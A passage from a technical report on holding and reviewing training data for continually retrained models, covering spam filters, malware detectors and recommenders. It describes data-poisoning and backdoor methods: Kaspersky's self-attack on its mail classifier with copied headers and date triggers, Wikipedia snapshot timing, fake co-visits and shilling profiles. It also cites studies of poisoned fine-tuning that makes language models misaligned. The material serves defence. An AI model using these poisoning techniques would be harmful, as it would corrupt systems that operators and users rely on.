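The canary test was meant to catch what the filter missed. In 22 of 30 runs, it triggered a rollback after the corruption began. The policy still scored only 301,518, well below detector-triggered retraining (327,337) and periodic retraining (324,879), and beat only the policies that never retrain.

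The graduated policy also lost on the blatant version, where the filter worked almost perfectly. One reason is that it retrains as soon as 70 percent of the labels have arrived, so its models learned from as few as 1,890 examples while the others used 2,700. It may also have lost because the fault never ended, so a model trained on records in the wrong units suited the records it would keep receiving. Holding should help more when the fault is temporary. On the electricity stream with a temporary fault, the policy beat detector-triggered retraining by 207 points but lost to periodic retraining by 387.

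### Why a slow cycle fails

The full adaptation cycle of about 6,390 examples is the sum of three waits:

(800 + 0.7 × 2,700) + (800 + 300/0.2) + (800 + 600) = 2,690 + 2,300 + 1,400.

The first bracket is the wait for enough labels to retrain. The other two are the canary stages, and each includes another label delay of 800 examples. A slow detector adds no delay unless detection takes longer than the wait in the first bracket.

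If the next change arrives before the cycle finishes, the new model is already out of date when it takes over. One weather stream switched back and forth every 2,253 examples, and the graduated policy did worse than never responding in 25 of 30 runs. Rapid changes also make the third condition unreliable, because the "before" period then includes data from earlier phases. On this stream, the estimate of the old accuracy was off by 31 points, six times the drop that permits a retrain.

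Sadeghian and colleagues had predicted this pattern. On the three streams where changes were far enough apart, the policy beat detector-triggered retraining on two when the penalty was one error, and on the third when the penalty was above 64 errors. On the four streams where changes were too close together, it lost on three and roughly tied on one. These results are encouraging, but the test covered only seven streams, and one of the wins became a loss when the team repeated it with a different kind of model.

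Reviewing held data would lengthen the cycle. If the email provider receives 10,000 reports a day, a week's review would add 70,000 examples, about eleven times the length of the cycle without review. The filter could then keep up only with changes that come more than a week apart.

### When to end a hold

A fixed hold may outlast the fault that caused it and stop the model from learning a genuine change that follows soon afterwards. Sadeghian and colleagues compared their two kinds of hold with a single fixed hold of 5,000 examples. They designed a stream in which a temporary fault causes a rollback and a genuine change follows, and counted how often each hold was still active when the change came.

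This never happened with either version. In every run, an unrelated rollback started the fixed hold about 4,000 examples before the fault, so the hold was already running when the fault began and expired before the genuine change. The fixed version held the model for 11 percent of the stream, compared with 6 to 7 percent for the other version, with no measurable effect on the score.

They then built a second stream with 2,266 corrupt examples, followed by 500 clean ones and then the genuine change. This time, in all 30 runs, the fixed hold was still in force when the change came, while the hold that ends after 200 clean examples had ended 146 examples earlier. Accuracy was 67.0 percent with the shorter hold and 62.5 percent with the fixed hold.

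They designed the second stream to produce this result, so it shows that early release can help but not how often it will. If the change had come 200 examples earlier, both versions would have been on hold when it happened. The release rule also suits faults better than attacks, because a broken feed that has sent 200 clean records is probably repaired, while a spammer can pause for 200 reports and then resume.

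### What an attack would change

The policies learn only from labels that are ordinary recorded answers or follow a pattern the model is supposed to learn. A wave of false "not spam" reports, which makes a spam filter seem to need retraining, could meet all three conditions. The input filter would not flag the messages because they are ordinary. In the canary test, a new spam filter trained on the false reports would agree with them more often than the old one does, so it could win.

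The models are also small. Most tests used a decision tree retrained from scratch on at most 2,700 table rows. On the blatantly corrupted flight records, replacing the tree with another simple model raised the graduated policy's accuracy from 54.3 to 58.3 percent, a gain about as large as the gap between the policies. The results may therefore not carry over to large neural networks, which are slower to retrain and can forget what they learned earlier.

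### Drift2Act

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, emphasize checking the model more than testing its replacement. Their system, Drift2Act, requests labels for a random sample of recent examples and uses them to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. If that limit is at most 20 percent, the system keeps running and makes only adjustments that use few resources. Otherwise it hands some cases to a fallback, such as human reviewers, and schedules a rollback or a retrain. The system must wait a minimum period between one rollback or retrain and the next.

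The handover protects users immediately, which a hold on training data cannot do. For a spam filter, the provider's own staff could supply the sampled labels, so false reports would not affect those labels.

The upper limit is the error rate in the sample plus a margin for chance:

upper limit = sample error rate + √( ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of labels and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Drift2Act lowers δ over time so that the guarantee covers the whole stream. Starting from δ = 0.05, a sample with no errors at all needs about 180 labels at the first step to bring the limit under 20 percent, and about 370 at the thousandth. The guarantee also lags behind events, because it covers only examples old enough to have labels.

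Lamaakal and colleagues tested the system on a stream of tissue images whose source switches from one hospital to another. A retrain costs 12 units, a rollback 1.5, and handing over cases 0.3 per step.

| Policy | Total cost | Steps with error above 20 percent | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Adapt to new images continuously | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
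| Drift2Act without the error limit | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The results on two other image streams were similar. But Drift2Act's error rate excludes the cases it hands over, whereas a policy that retrains on a schedule has to answer every case. Some of Drift2Act's advantage may therefore come from handing over hard cases. That cannot explain all of it, because a policy that handed over uncertain cases but never adapted still had 14 bad steps. Continuous adaptation was almost as safe as Drift2Act, as expected when none of the new data are malicious.

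### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, tested whether retraining on an alarm beats retraining on a schedule, as it should if alarms are a good guide to when a model needs new data. The 3,933 runs each had a fixed budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrains. The table shows accuracy on artificial data after the change, for models that stay frozen between retrains.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
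|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN raises an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly performed best except when the change kept recurring, where the differences were too small to be sure of. The error threshold often used up its budget on random noise before the real change, while ADWIN left most of its budget unused when the change was gradual.

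The error-threshold policy's accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3 to 71.7 percent when each retrain took 520 steps instead of 11. No retrain could start while another was under way, so the policy still had some of its retraining budget left when the change came. A compulsory wait after each retrain might also save budget for any policy that reacts to too many alarms.

For models that also updated on every example, no retraining policy made a practically important difference in 54 comparisons, and models that were never retrained did as well as the others. Dasari assumed that correct labels arrive immediately and used only a simple linear model. An operator who adds a quarantine gives up some of the advantage of updating on every example.

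Alarms did better in a study of Android malware, which changes partly because malware writers want to evade detection. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) ordered samples from five malware families by date and split them into batches of 50. They retrained either at every batch or only when the way the samples clustered had changed noticeably. Retraining only after such changes required 256 models instead of 423 and lost less than 1 percent in accuracy on average. But this still meant retraining at about three batches in five, and they did not compare it with a fixed schedule of the same frequency. The saving may come as much from the batches being small and similar as from the detector.

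Whether a delay does harm also depends on what people ask the model to do. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of a firm that predicts house prices for customers who want mansions. If only the prices of studio flats change, retraining gains the firm almost nothing. The paper's method gives more weight to the model's errors on examples that resemble current requests, and retrains when the weighted error passes a threshold learned from past data.

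On electricity prices, this method retrained 2.4 times on average and was 68 percent accurate, while ADWIN retrained 20 times and was 72 percent accurate. On forest cover, this method retrained 17 times and was 66 percent accurate, while ADWIN retrained 43 times and was 80 percent accurate. These figures are averages over many settings of the penalty for retraining, including high ones at which the method accepts a less accurate model by design. By the same logic, the email provider loses little by holding reports about a shop that is sending no mail, but it loses more as soon as the shop starts sending receipts again.

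## How held data are reviewed and what review catches

Suppose the email provider quarantines Tuesday's 60,000 "not spam" reports for a week. Meanwhile, it can learn more about them from correct labels that arrive late, corrections by other people, checks on where the reports came from, a trial update tested on trusted data, or staff who read the messages.

### Labels that arrive late

Some of the clearest figures on what waiting reveals come from malware detection. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) studied 1.1 million program files from VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on each file people submit. Of the files scanned more than once, 29.6 percent were flagged by at least five more products at the last scan than at the first, and only 0.25 percent were flagged by at least five fewer.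 An early "malicious" verdict was therefore much more reliable than an early "harmless" one.

Miller and colleagues also cite the security firm Damballa, which reported that 66 percent of malware was detected within a day, 72 percent within a week and 93 percent within a month. With these rates in the earlier break-even example, a one-day hold gains the most and a 30-day hold loses, because each day after the first adds only about one percentage point to the share detected.

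An operator can also use late labels without quarantining any data, by storing old training data and retraining on it with the corrected labels. Miller and colleagues retrained a malware detector every week on the labels available at the time, and it caught 76 percent of malware while wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless files. Replacing each early label with the final one after four weeks raised the detection rate to 80 percent, and doing so after one week raised it to 84 percent. Those gains are upper bounds, because some malware stays undetected for longer than that.

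The email provider is less able to review held data than an antivirus company because, for most messages, the only label it ever gets is the user's report, which is what the review has to verify.

### Corrections by other people

Volunteers review Wikipedia edits and undo most vandalism quickly. But developers train language models on periodic snapshots of the site, and an attacker can time a bad edit to land just before a snapshot is taken.

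In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated how often an attacker could get a malicious edit into a Wikipedia snapshot before it is reverted. Snapshots of the English Wikipedia start on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the snapshot program reads articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. To allow for uncertainty about the true snapshot times, they assume the attacker can place an edit within about an hour of the snapshot. About 32 percent of reversions take longer than that.

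Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit history, and made no malicious edits, to estimate how much of a Wikipedia snapshot an attacker could poison. Their conservative estimate for English is 6.5 percent of articles. It allows for edits that would come too late for the snapshot and edits that editors would undo in time, but assumes that nobody would block the attacker's accounts or limit his edits. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2 percent and the highest figure was 25.3 percent.

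One proposed defence is an unconditional hold. Wikipedia would take the snapshot, wait a day, and apply any corrections made during that time before releasing it. It would accept corrections only from trusted editors, because attackers could otherwise use the day to delete good text. In the edit history, half of all reversions came within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so a day's wait would cut the vandalism that gets through to a fifth. However, these percentages cover only edits that were eventually reverted. They exclude subtle falsehoods that no editor noticed, so the real catch rate must be lower.

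Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots, and the IC3 guidance was still recommending such a hold in 2025. Dataset maintainers acted faster on a second attack from the same paper, in which someone buys an expired web domain and replaces the pictures that an image dataset links to. Six datasets now include a digital fingerprint of each picture so that downloaders can reject any that have changed. The check is strict, because even resizing a picture changes its fingerprint. Of 2.9 million pictures from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals.

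Waiting works on Wikipedia because the held text is public and thousands of people have a reason to correct it. Nobody outside the provider sees spam reports, so holding them for a week brings no corrections unless the provider seeks them, for example by asking the shop about its receipts.

### Scanning again with newer rules

*DeepQuarantine for Suspicious Mail* (Benkovich, Dedenok and Golubev, 2020) describes a product from the antivirus company Kaspersky that holds suspicious email before delivery. Like a quarantine for training data, it relies on evidence arriving during the hold.

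1. A message passes the customer's ordinary spam filters.
2. The customer's software sends some of the message's technical headers to Kaspersky. A neural network looks at the message's identifier, the order of its headers and the name of the program that sent it, all of which spammers often forge badly. It does not read the text.
3. If the message looks suspicious, it goes into a quarantine folder on the customer's computer. If the answer takes too long, the software delivers the message.
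4. During the hold, Kaspersky's analysts and automated systems write new detection rules, using spam from all over its network.
5. When the time is up, the ordinary filters scan the message again with the new rules, and the software either blocks or delivers it.

The system therefore delivers a held message if the network is slow or if the new rules find nothing. This default suits business email, where losing a genuine message can do more harm than letting one piece of spam through.

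Benkovich and colleagues trained the network on 120 million messages and tested it on 40 million later ones, about 40 percent of them spam. It flagged 82.3 percent of the spam, and 99.8 percent of the messages it flagged were spam. At those rates, it would delay about 26,000 of the 24 million legitimate messages, or one in 900. In real use, ordinary filters have already removed some of the spam, so legitimate messages probably make up more than 0.2 percent of the quarantine. In a four-week live trial, the system caught as much as 30 percent of the spam that Kaspersky had previously missed.

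The email provider could do the same with reports, running last week's held reports through this week's rules before training on them. If its staff have identified the spammer's campaign by then, the second scan removes his reports without anyone having to read each one.

### Testing a trial update

A more direct way to judge held data is to train a copy of the model on them and test the copy. Kaspersky tried this on DeepQuarantine by deliberately poisoning it. The network learns from mail sent to Kaspersky's customers, labeled by the company's spam engine, so anyone who can send them spam can add to the training data.

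*How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, an article on Kaspersky's Securelist site, describes an attacker who wants a rival company's mail to be quarantined. He sends spam with obvious phishing links but copies the headers of the rival's mail. The engine correctly labels his messages as spam, and the network learns to associate those headers with spam. As with the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, checking the labels would reveal no errors.

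With this ordinary skewing attack, the network became strongly inclined to hold the rival's mail once about 5 percent of the training data was poisoned. In a training set of 100 million messages, that is 5 million, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably notice. A backdoor attack needed only 0.1 percent, or 100,000 messages. Some mail programs put the date in the message identifier, so the researchers put the new model's release date in the poisoned headers, which made the model suspicious of the rival's mail on that day.

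In both attacks, precision (the share of held messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the model holds) hardly changed. A likely reason is that the researchers put the same proportion of poison into the test data as into the training data, as would happen if both came from the same stream. Recognizing the poison then raises the poisoned model's scores, while the rival's genuine mail makes up too little of the test to lower them much. Test data from a trusted source would prevent the poison from inflating the scores, but the test would still miss the damage unless it included enough of the rival's mail.

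Kaspersky therefore added a test that compares the scores the old and new models give to legitimate mail. If the new model has learned to treat one company's mail as suspicious, a small bump appears among the high scores. Standard statistical tests were no use. On large samples they flagged differences between two clean models, and on small samples they often missed the attack because the samples contained none of the rival's messages. The researchers switched to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other. They set the alarm level by measuring how much this distance varies between models trained on clean data from different periods. The new test detected the skewing attack and the release-day backdoor.

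Every pre-release test missed a backdoor triggered by a date one year after the release. Securelist warns that trying the model on a small group of customers would not help, because the trigger does not appear in anyone's mail until that date. A tester could change the dates in legitimate mail and see whether the scores jump, but would first have to think of dates as a possible trigger. Inspecting the held data may be easier in this case, because every poisoned message has an identifier dated after the day it arrived. Simply comparing that date with the mail server's clock would reveal the mismatch.

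Two findings from 2026 suggest that the problem extends to language models. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, causing it to behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a backdoor once clean data are added. A trial update should therefore use the same data mixture as the real update, since testing the held batch alone could be misleading.

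### Checking where data came from

Reviewers who cannot judge a single training example may be able to judge its source. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, group training data by origin, such as the sensor or account that supplied them. They train one model on all the data and another without a particular group, then compare the two on a small trusted dataset. If the model trained without the group does better, they discard the whole group. The impact test that Nelson and colleagues tried on SpamBayes evaluates single messages in a similar way. A whole group affects the model more than a single message does, so its effect is easier to measure, and there are fewer groups to test.

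The method can also work without trusted data, as long as each source's data are left out of the test set used to evaluate that source. Baracaldo and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulation in which an attacker's points were in both the training and test data. Removing them from the training data alone improved the model, but its measured accuracy fell from 82 to 78 percent because the attacker's test points now counted as errors. Removing them from both sets raised the measured accuracy to 93 percent and showed that the source was harmful.

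The table gives accuracy in percent for one simulated attack on a network of sensors that each supplied 50 examples. There are two classes, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

| Sensors the attacker controls | No defence | Testing single examples | Testing whole sensors | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 20% | 62.1 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 93.0 |
| 40% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 73.8 | 92.7 |
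| 70% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 91.4 |

Testing whole sensors helped a lot when the attacker controlled 20 to 40 percent of them. At 10 percent it did worse than no defence, probably because the rule discards a sensor whenever the model does even slightly better without it, which will sometimes happen by chance with a sensor the attacker doesn't control.

In these tests every sensor was either completely honest or dishonest, and the attacker only wanted to lower overall accuracy. A spammer can mix true and false reports in each account, or plant a backdoor that leaves accuracy on the trusted data unchanged. He can also spread his reports over thousands of accounts, so that no single account has a measurable effect. The provider would then have to group accounts by a shared feature such as network address, but Securelist points out that an attacker can avoid this grouping by using a network of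 hijacked computers.

The trusted data also have to be recent. If they contain only the shop's old receipts, honest reports about the new ones may appear harmful. The provider could ask the shop for samples of the new design, which would also answer the original question about Tuesday's surge.

### What people have time to check

Each of these methods leaves some cases for people to decide. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) define two measures of this work. Quarantine cost is the number of items that a classifier sets aside because its predictions for them are uncertain, all of which need checking by hand. Labelling cost is the number of items that experts label to train the model.

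They measured both over two years of Android apps, using a malware classifier trained on earlier apps. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the two years.

| Policy | Apps quarantined | Apps labelled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Quarantine doubtful apps | 10,283 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Label the most doubtful 1% each month and retrain | 0 | 709 | 0.71 |
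| Label the most doubtful 5% each month and retrain | 0 | 3,589 | 0.78 |
| Label everything and retrain | 0 | 71,988 | 0.82 |

Labelling 709 apps and learning from them worked about as well as setting aside 10,283. With a second classifier, quarantine lowered the score slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28. These results favour sending reviewers a few well-chosen items and training on their answers, but the labels in the experiment were all assumed correct and nobody was poisoning the data.

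In *Transcending TRANSCEND*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) built a more selective quarantine. It sets aside each new app that is unusual compared with earlier apps of the class the classifier assigned it to. They trained the classifier on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Without quarantine, the classifier was worse than random guessing within a year. Two of the three versions of the quarantine kept the F1 score on the remaining apps above 0.8 for two years, and the classifier would otherwise have missed every malicious app that those two versions set aside.

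The quarantine received about 26 apps a day, or about 38,600 over four years. The collection contains only 26,387 malicious apps, so at least 12,000 of the quarantined apps were harmless. The daily number also rose from year to year as the apps changed, so reviewers had the most work when the classifier was least reliable.

Barbero and colleagues expected their quarantine to receive about 20 apps a day at the limit they set. They describe this as well below 80 samples a day, which they say is Miller and colleagues' estimate of what an average company can label. Pendlebury and colleagues cite the same estimate. But in Miller and colleagues' paper, 80 a day is the budget of a simulated reviewer, and about the point where extra reviews stopped helping much, not a measurement of how many samples companies can label.

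The simulation still shows what reviews achieve. At a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, the detector caught 72 percent of malware with no reviews, 77 percent with 10 a day and 89 percent with 80 a day. When the reviewer recognized only 90 percent of malicious files and mislabeled 5 percent of harmless ones, detection with 80 reviews a day fell to 82 percent. Results also depended on which files were reviewed. The full method sent reviewers the most suspicious files that it could not already label as malicious. At a stricter false alarm rate, sending the files the model was least sure about instead caught 17 percentage points less malware.

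Reviewing even a small percentage of the data can be a lot of work. *Mateen* (Alotaibi and Maffeis, 2024) describes a system that looks for attacks on computer networks and asks people to label only 1 percent of the traffic records it receives. The system tests whether each batch of 50,000 records differs from recent training data. If a batch differs, the system picks a varied sample for experts to label and learns only from the records they mark as harmless. The other 99 percent never enter training, so poisoned records can get in only through a reviewer's mistake. Mateen raised the F1 score by 4.13 percent on a dataset with slight changes and by 72.6 percent on one with large changes.

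One percent of a batch is 500 records. One test dataset has 151 batches from a single week of traffic, so if every batch differed from the training data, experts would have to label about 75,000 records. At 80 records a day, that would take more than two and a half years.

Random spot checks take less time but can miss small attacks. If 5 percent of held reports are false, as in Kaspersky's skewing attack, a random sample of 80 has a 98 percent chance of including at least one. If 0.1 percent are false, as in the backdoor attack, the chance is about 8 percent, and the provider would need to check about 3,000 reports to raise it to 95 percent. The reviewer would still have to recognize that the report is false.

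### When the queue is too long

Suppose the provider's alarms put 120 reports a day into quarantine, 12 false and 108 honest. Its staff can review 80 a day, in order of arrival, so the backlog grows by 40 a day. Each report has a deadline of seven days. A report that arrives on day 14 has 560 others ahead of it and waits seven days. From day 21, 40 reports a day reach their deadline without a review, and the provider must release them into training or reject them automatically.

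The table shows daily results once the queue is full, assuming reviewers recognize 90 percent of false reports and wrongly reject 5 percent of honest ones, like the imperfect reviewer in Miller and colleagues' simulation. In the last two rows, a spammer floods the quarantine with 360 truthful reports a day, which the results exclude.

| Reports held per day | At the deadline | False reports that reach training | Honest reports lost |
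|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Release | 4.8 of 12 | 3.6 of 108 |
| 120 | Reject | 0.8 of 12 | 39.6 of 108 |
| 480 | Release | 10.2 of 12 | 0.9 of 108 |
| 480 | Reject | 0.2 of 12 | 90.9 of 108 |

Automatic release reduces the catch rate from 90 to 60 percent without the flood and to 15 percent with it. With the flood, the quarantine does little except delay the poison by a week. Automatic rejection keeps almost all the poison out, but during the flood the provider loses 84 percent of the honest reports it holds. If those reports concern the shop's new receipts, the filter hardly learns about the receipts.

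Items still unreviewed at the deadline can be automatically released or rejected. Miller and colleagues' detector treats files beyond the review budget as harmless, which in effect releases them. Automatic release makes sense when most unreviewed items are harmless and the model needs fresh examples. Automatic rejection is safer when a small amount of poisoned data can do lasting damage and the provider has other sources of the same information.

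The provider can also group reports by source and check three from each, so that 80 reviews a day cover 26 sources. When every report from a source is false, a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time will reject at least two of the three in 97 percent of cases, and the provider can then reject everything from that source. The 97 percent figure assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent, but a well-made imitation could fool the reviewer all three times. A source that mixes true and false reports could also pass.

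### What engineers do with alarms

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who run machine learning models in products ranging from chatbots to autonomous vehicles. The later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024), suggests how much attention quarantined data might receive.

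Many teams retrain automatically as new data come in, from hourly to every few months. None of the engineers reported a scientific method for choosing the interval, and one described the choice as "finger to the wind". One engineer received feedback at least two weeks late and sometimes not at all. To avoid such delays, another organization paid freelancers to label about 20 examples a day, which is a quarter of the daily labeling budget in the queue example.

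Alarms are common and mostly unimportant. One engineer said about 90 percent needed no immediate action and remembered only one critical alarm in years. Others described colleagues overwhelmed by false alarms. Teams that get too many sometimes silence them, which can hide a real fall in performance. One company was building a model to suppress the types of alarm its engineers usually ignored. If each of those alarms started a hold, most held data would be harmless, and a tired reviewer could reasonably release them without reading them.

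When a model goes wrong, engineers often add a hand-written rule for the mistake, or switch to an older or simpler model kept in reserve, instead of retraining. One team has a routine that would suit a quarantine. Every failed prediction goes into a queue, three people review the queue together once a week, and analysts then collect similar examples for future tests. Three people meeting weekly could review a modest number of grouped cases, but not tens of thousands of separate reports.

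### Official guidance and law

Official texts mostly tell operators to control their training data without specifying how. The US-led IC3 guidance of 2025 recommends recording where data come from and using digital signatures to show who changed them. During a hold, reviewers can use these records to check the data's origin, but not to determine whether a correctly signed report is true.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2025. It lists defences against three kinds of poisoning: attacks that make a model worse overall, attacks aimed at particular examples, and backdoors. One defence is to clean the training data before use, which assumes that poisoned examples usually differ from the rest. Kaspersky's experiment shows how an attacker can exploit that assumption by copying a genuine company's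 headers. The NIST taxonomy does not set a waiting period or a minimum amount of review.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developer must also reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. A quarantine could help meet both duties, but the article does not require one.

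An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). An ordinary spam filter would normally fall outside both groups, so the email provider could still decide how long to hold its reports and who reads them.

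## Attacks through feedback on recommender, spam and moderation systems

Large online services train their systems on what users do. A video site trains its recommender on clicks, an email provider trains its filter on reports, and a social network uses complaints to find posts that break its rules. As with "not spam" reports, these records depend on the system that later learns from them. For example, viewers can click on a suggestion only if the site shows it. So when coordinated users add false records, the harm can spread to the data from honest users. If the false records change what the system shows, honest users react to the change, and their reactions go into the next round of training.

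Once a poisoned batch has been in use for a few days, part of the damage is in honest records that reviewers have no reason to reject. But some of the best-documented attacks on platforms don't need to change a model at all. A false complaint that gets an account suspended works immediately, and holding back training data does nothing for the victim.

### One batch of fake views

Co-visitation recommenders suggest items that people have often viewed together. Suppose a video site shows two suggestions next to a popular video, A. It scores each candidate by its co-visits with A (the number of times people watched the two together), divided by the product of the two videos' view counts so that the most popular videos aren't suggested next to everything. A's view count is the same for every candidate, so the ranking next to A depends only on co-visits divided by the candidate's views.

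Video B has 2,000 views and 400 co-visits with video A, and dividing co-visits by views gives it a score of 0.20. Video C has 1,000 views and 150 co-visits, a score of 0.15. Video T has 500 views and 20 co-visits, a score of 0.04. The site therefore suggests B first and C second to A's viewers. It updates its counts nightly. One night, T's owner runs a script that opens A and then T 80 times. A gets 1,000 viewers a day, of whom 8 percent click on the first suggestion and 5 percent on the second, regardless of which videos are suggested.

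| | T's views | T's co-visits with A | Score | T's place next to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 500 | 20 | 0.04 | Not shown |
| After 80 fake co-visits | 580 | 100 | 0.17 | Second |
| One day later | 630 | 150 | 0.24 | First |
| Two days later | 710 | 230 | 0.32 | First |

On the first day, 50 honest viewers click on T, which moves it past B, now at 0.23. On the second day, another 80 click on it because it ranks first. Honest viewers have then produced 130 of T's 210 new co-visits, and T looks like a video that is gaining popularity naturally.

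If the site deletes the 80 fake co-visits after one day, T's score drops to 70/550, or 0.13, and C gets its place back. If it waits two days, T still has 150 real co-visits from 630 views, and its score of 0.24 is enough for second place. Deleting the fake records then no longer undoes the attack. The site would also have to discard the clicks that its own suggestion produced, or else restore the counts from before the attack.

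Holding new co-visits for two days would prevent all of this if someone noticed the script before the hold ended. Otherwise the same sequence would start two days later. The site could also compare clicks with the number of times it showed each video. When T was in second place, 5 percent of viewers clicked it, the same share as for C in that position, so the new clicks are no evidence that viewers prefer T. This check works without identifying an attacker, but the site has to record which videos it showed to whom.

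### From fake visits to fake people

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, tried such attacks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They call a video like A an anchor, and they choose the anchors and the number of fake visits for each by solving an optimization problem. A similar method can push a rival's item out of the lists. An outsider doesn't know the site's co-visit counts but can estimate them by trial and error, using their own item as a probe.

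Each round on the real sites took 48 to 72 hours, so the experiments, which ran for about 21 days, had time for seven to ten rounds. If the sites had held new visits for a week, there would have been time for three at most. Holding data therefore also slows an attacker who learns by trial and error. Bursztein similarly advises telling attackers who probe a classifier as little as possible, as late as possible. Yang and colleagues suggest tests that block automated visitors, detection of fake co-visits, counting only registered users, and showing rounded view counts, such as "3,500+" instead of 3,827. They do not suggest a hold.

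Much of the other research concerns shilling attacks, which use fake profiles. The attacker opens accounts, gives each a plausible history of ratings or purchases, and adds the item he wants to promote. A recommender based on collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of similar people, then suggests that item to honest users whose histories resemble the fake ones. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter et al., 2026) traces such attacks back to 2004 and lists the standard methods. Fake accounts may rate random items, give each item its average rating, include bestsellers to resemble as many people as possible, or imitate one group of customers.

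Newer attacks make fake accounts harder to recognize. In *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) generate them with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. They argue that earlier attacks seldom both promoted an item strongly and looked realistic, which made the threat seem smaller than it is. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an attack that builds up a group of fake accounts over several rounds and limits how unusual each profile may look. The attacker cannot see the recommender's parameters or how the operator trains it.

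*AlignPoison* (2026) attacks generative recommenders, which produce the next item in a user's history much as a language model produces the next word. It adds fake histories that link a popular item to the attacker's item, so that the recommender suggests the attacker's item to people who chose the popular one. The attacker controls only a small share of the histories and needs no knowledge of the system beyond a public list of bestsellers. Because the popular item triggers the promotion, the attack resembles a backdoor. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes attacks on all users from attacks on one group, such as women. A group attack is harder to see in site-wide statistics because other users' recommendations needn't change.

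The usual measure of success in this research is the hit rate, the share of honest test users whose top K suggestions include the promoted item. If 30 of 1,000 test users see it in their top ten, the hit rate is 3 percent. The hit rate covers only the first set of suggestions after training and leaves out the honest clicks that follow, so it probably understates what an attack can achieve on a site whose model keeps training on new clicks.

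A hold triggered by a detected shift looks weak against these attacks. The 80 scripted visits to T were sudden, but a few realistic profiles added over weeks might not cause a visible shift. A surge that sets off the alarm may also be legitimate, for example if a news programme mentions the video. Holding all new data, whether or not a shift is detected, would at least give reviewers time. *SemanticShield* (2025) uses a language model to audit profiles for signs of shilling, and a site could run such an audit while it holds the data. The delay would most harm new videos and small sellers, because the recommender has little older data about them. There seems to be no public account of a large recommender quarantining suspicious clicks, so it is unknown whether any do.

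### A shift with no attacker

Recommenders can also distort their own data without any outside help. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study a user whose interests change in response to what the system shows. Let μ be the user's interest in an item. When the system shows the item, the user clicks with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ)).

A click raises μ by a small positive amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. The average change per showing is δp − δ(1 − p) = δ(2p − 1), which has the same sign as μ. A user with a mild interest (μ = 1) clicks 73 percent of the time, so the interest tends to grow. At μ = 3 the user clicks 95 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues call the process degenerate when interest can move arbitrarily far from where it began, and they prove that this happens under mild conditions if the system keeps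 showing the same item.

Jiang and colleagues simulated a system that showed a user five items at a time over 5,000 steps. They compared five ways of choosing the items, including two standard algorithms that mix items known to do well with less familiar ones. Under every method except random choice, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items that reinforced themselves most. This happened fastest when the system had perfect knowledge of how each item reinforces itself. Adding randomness to the choices doesn't always help, because it can lead the system to the most self-reinforcing items sooner. As a remedy, they propose continually adding new items and limiting how often each one appears.

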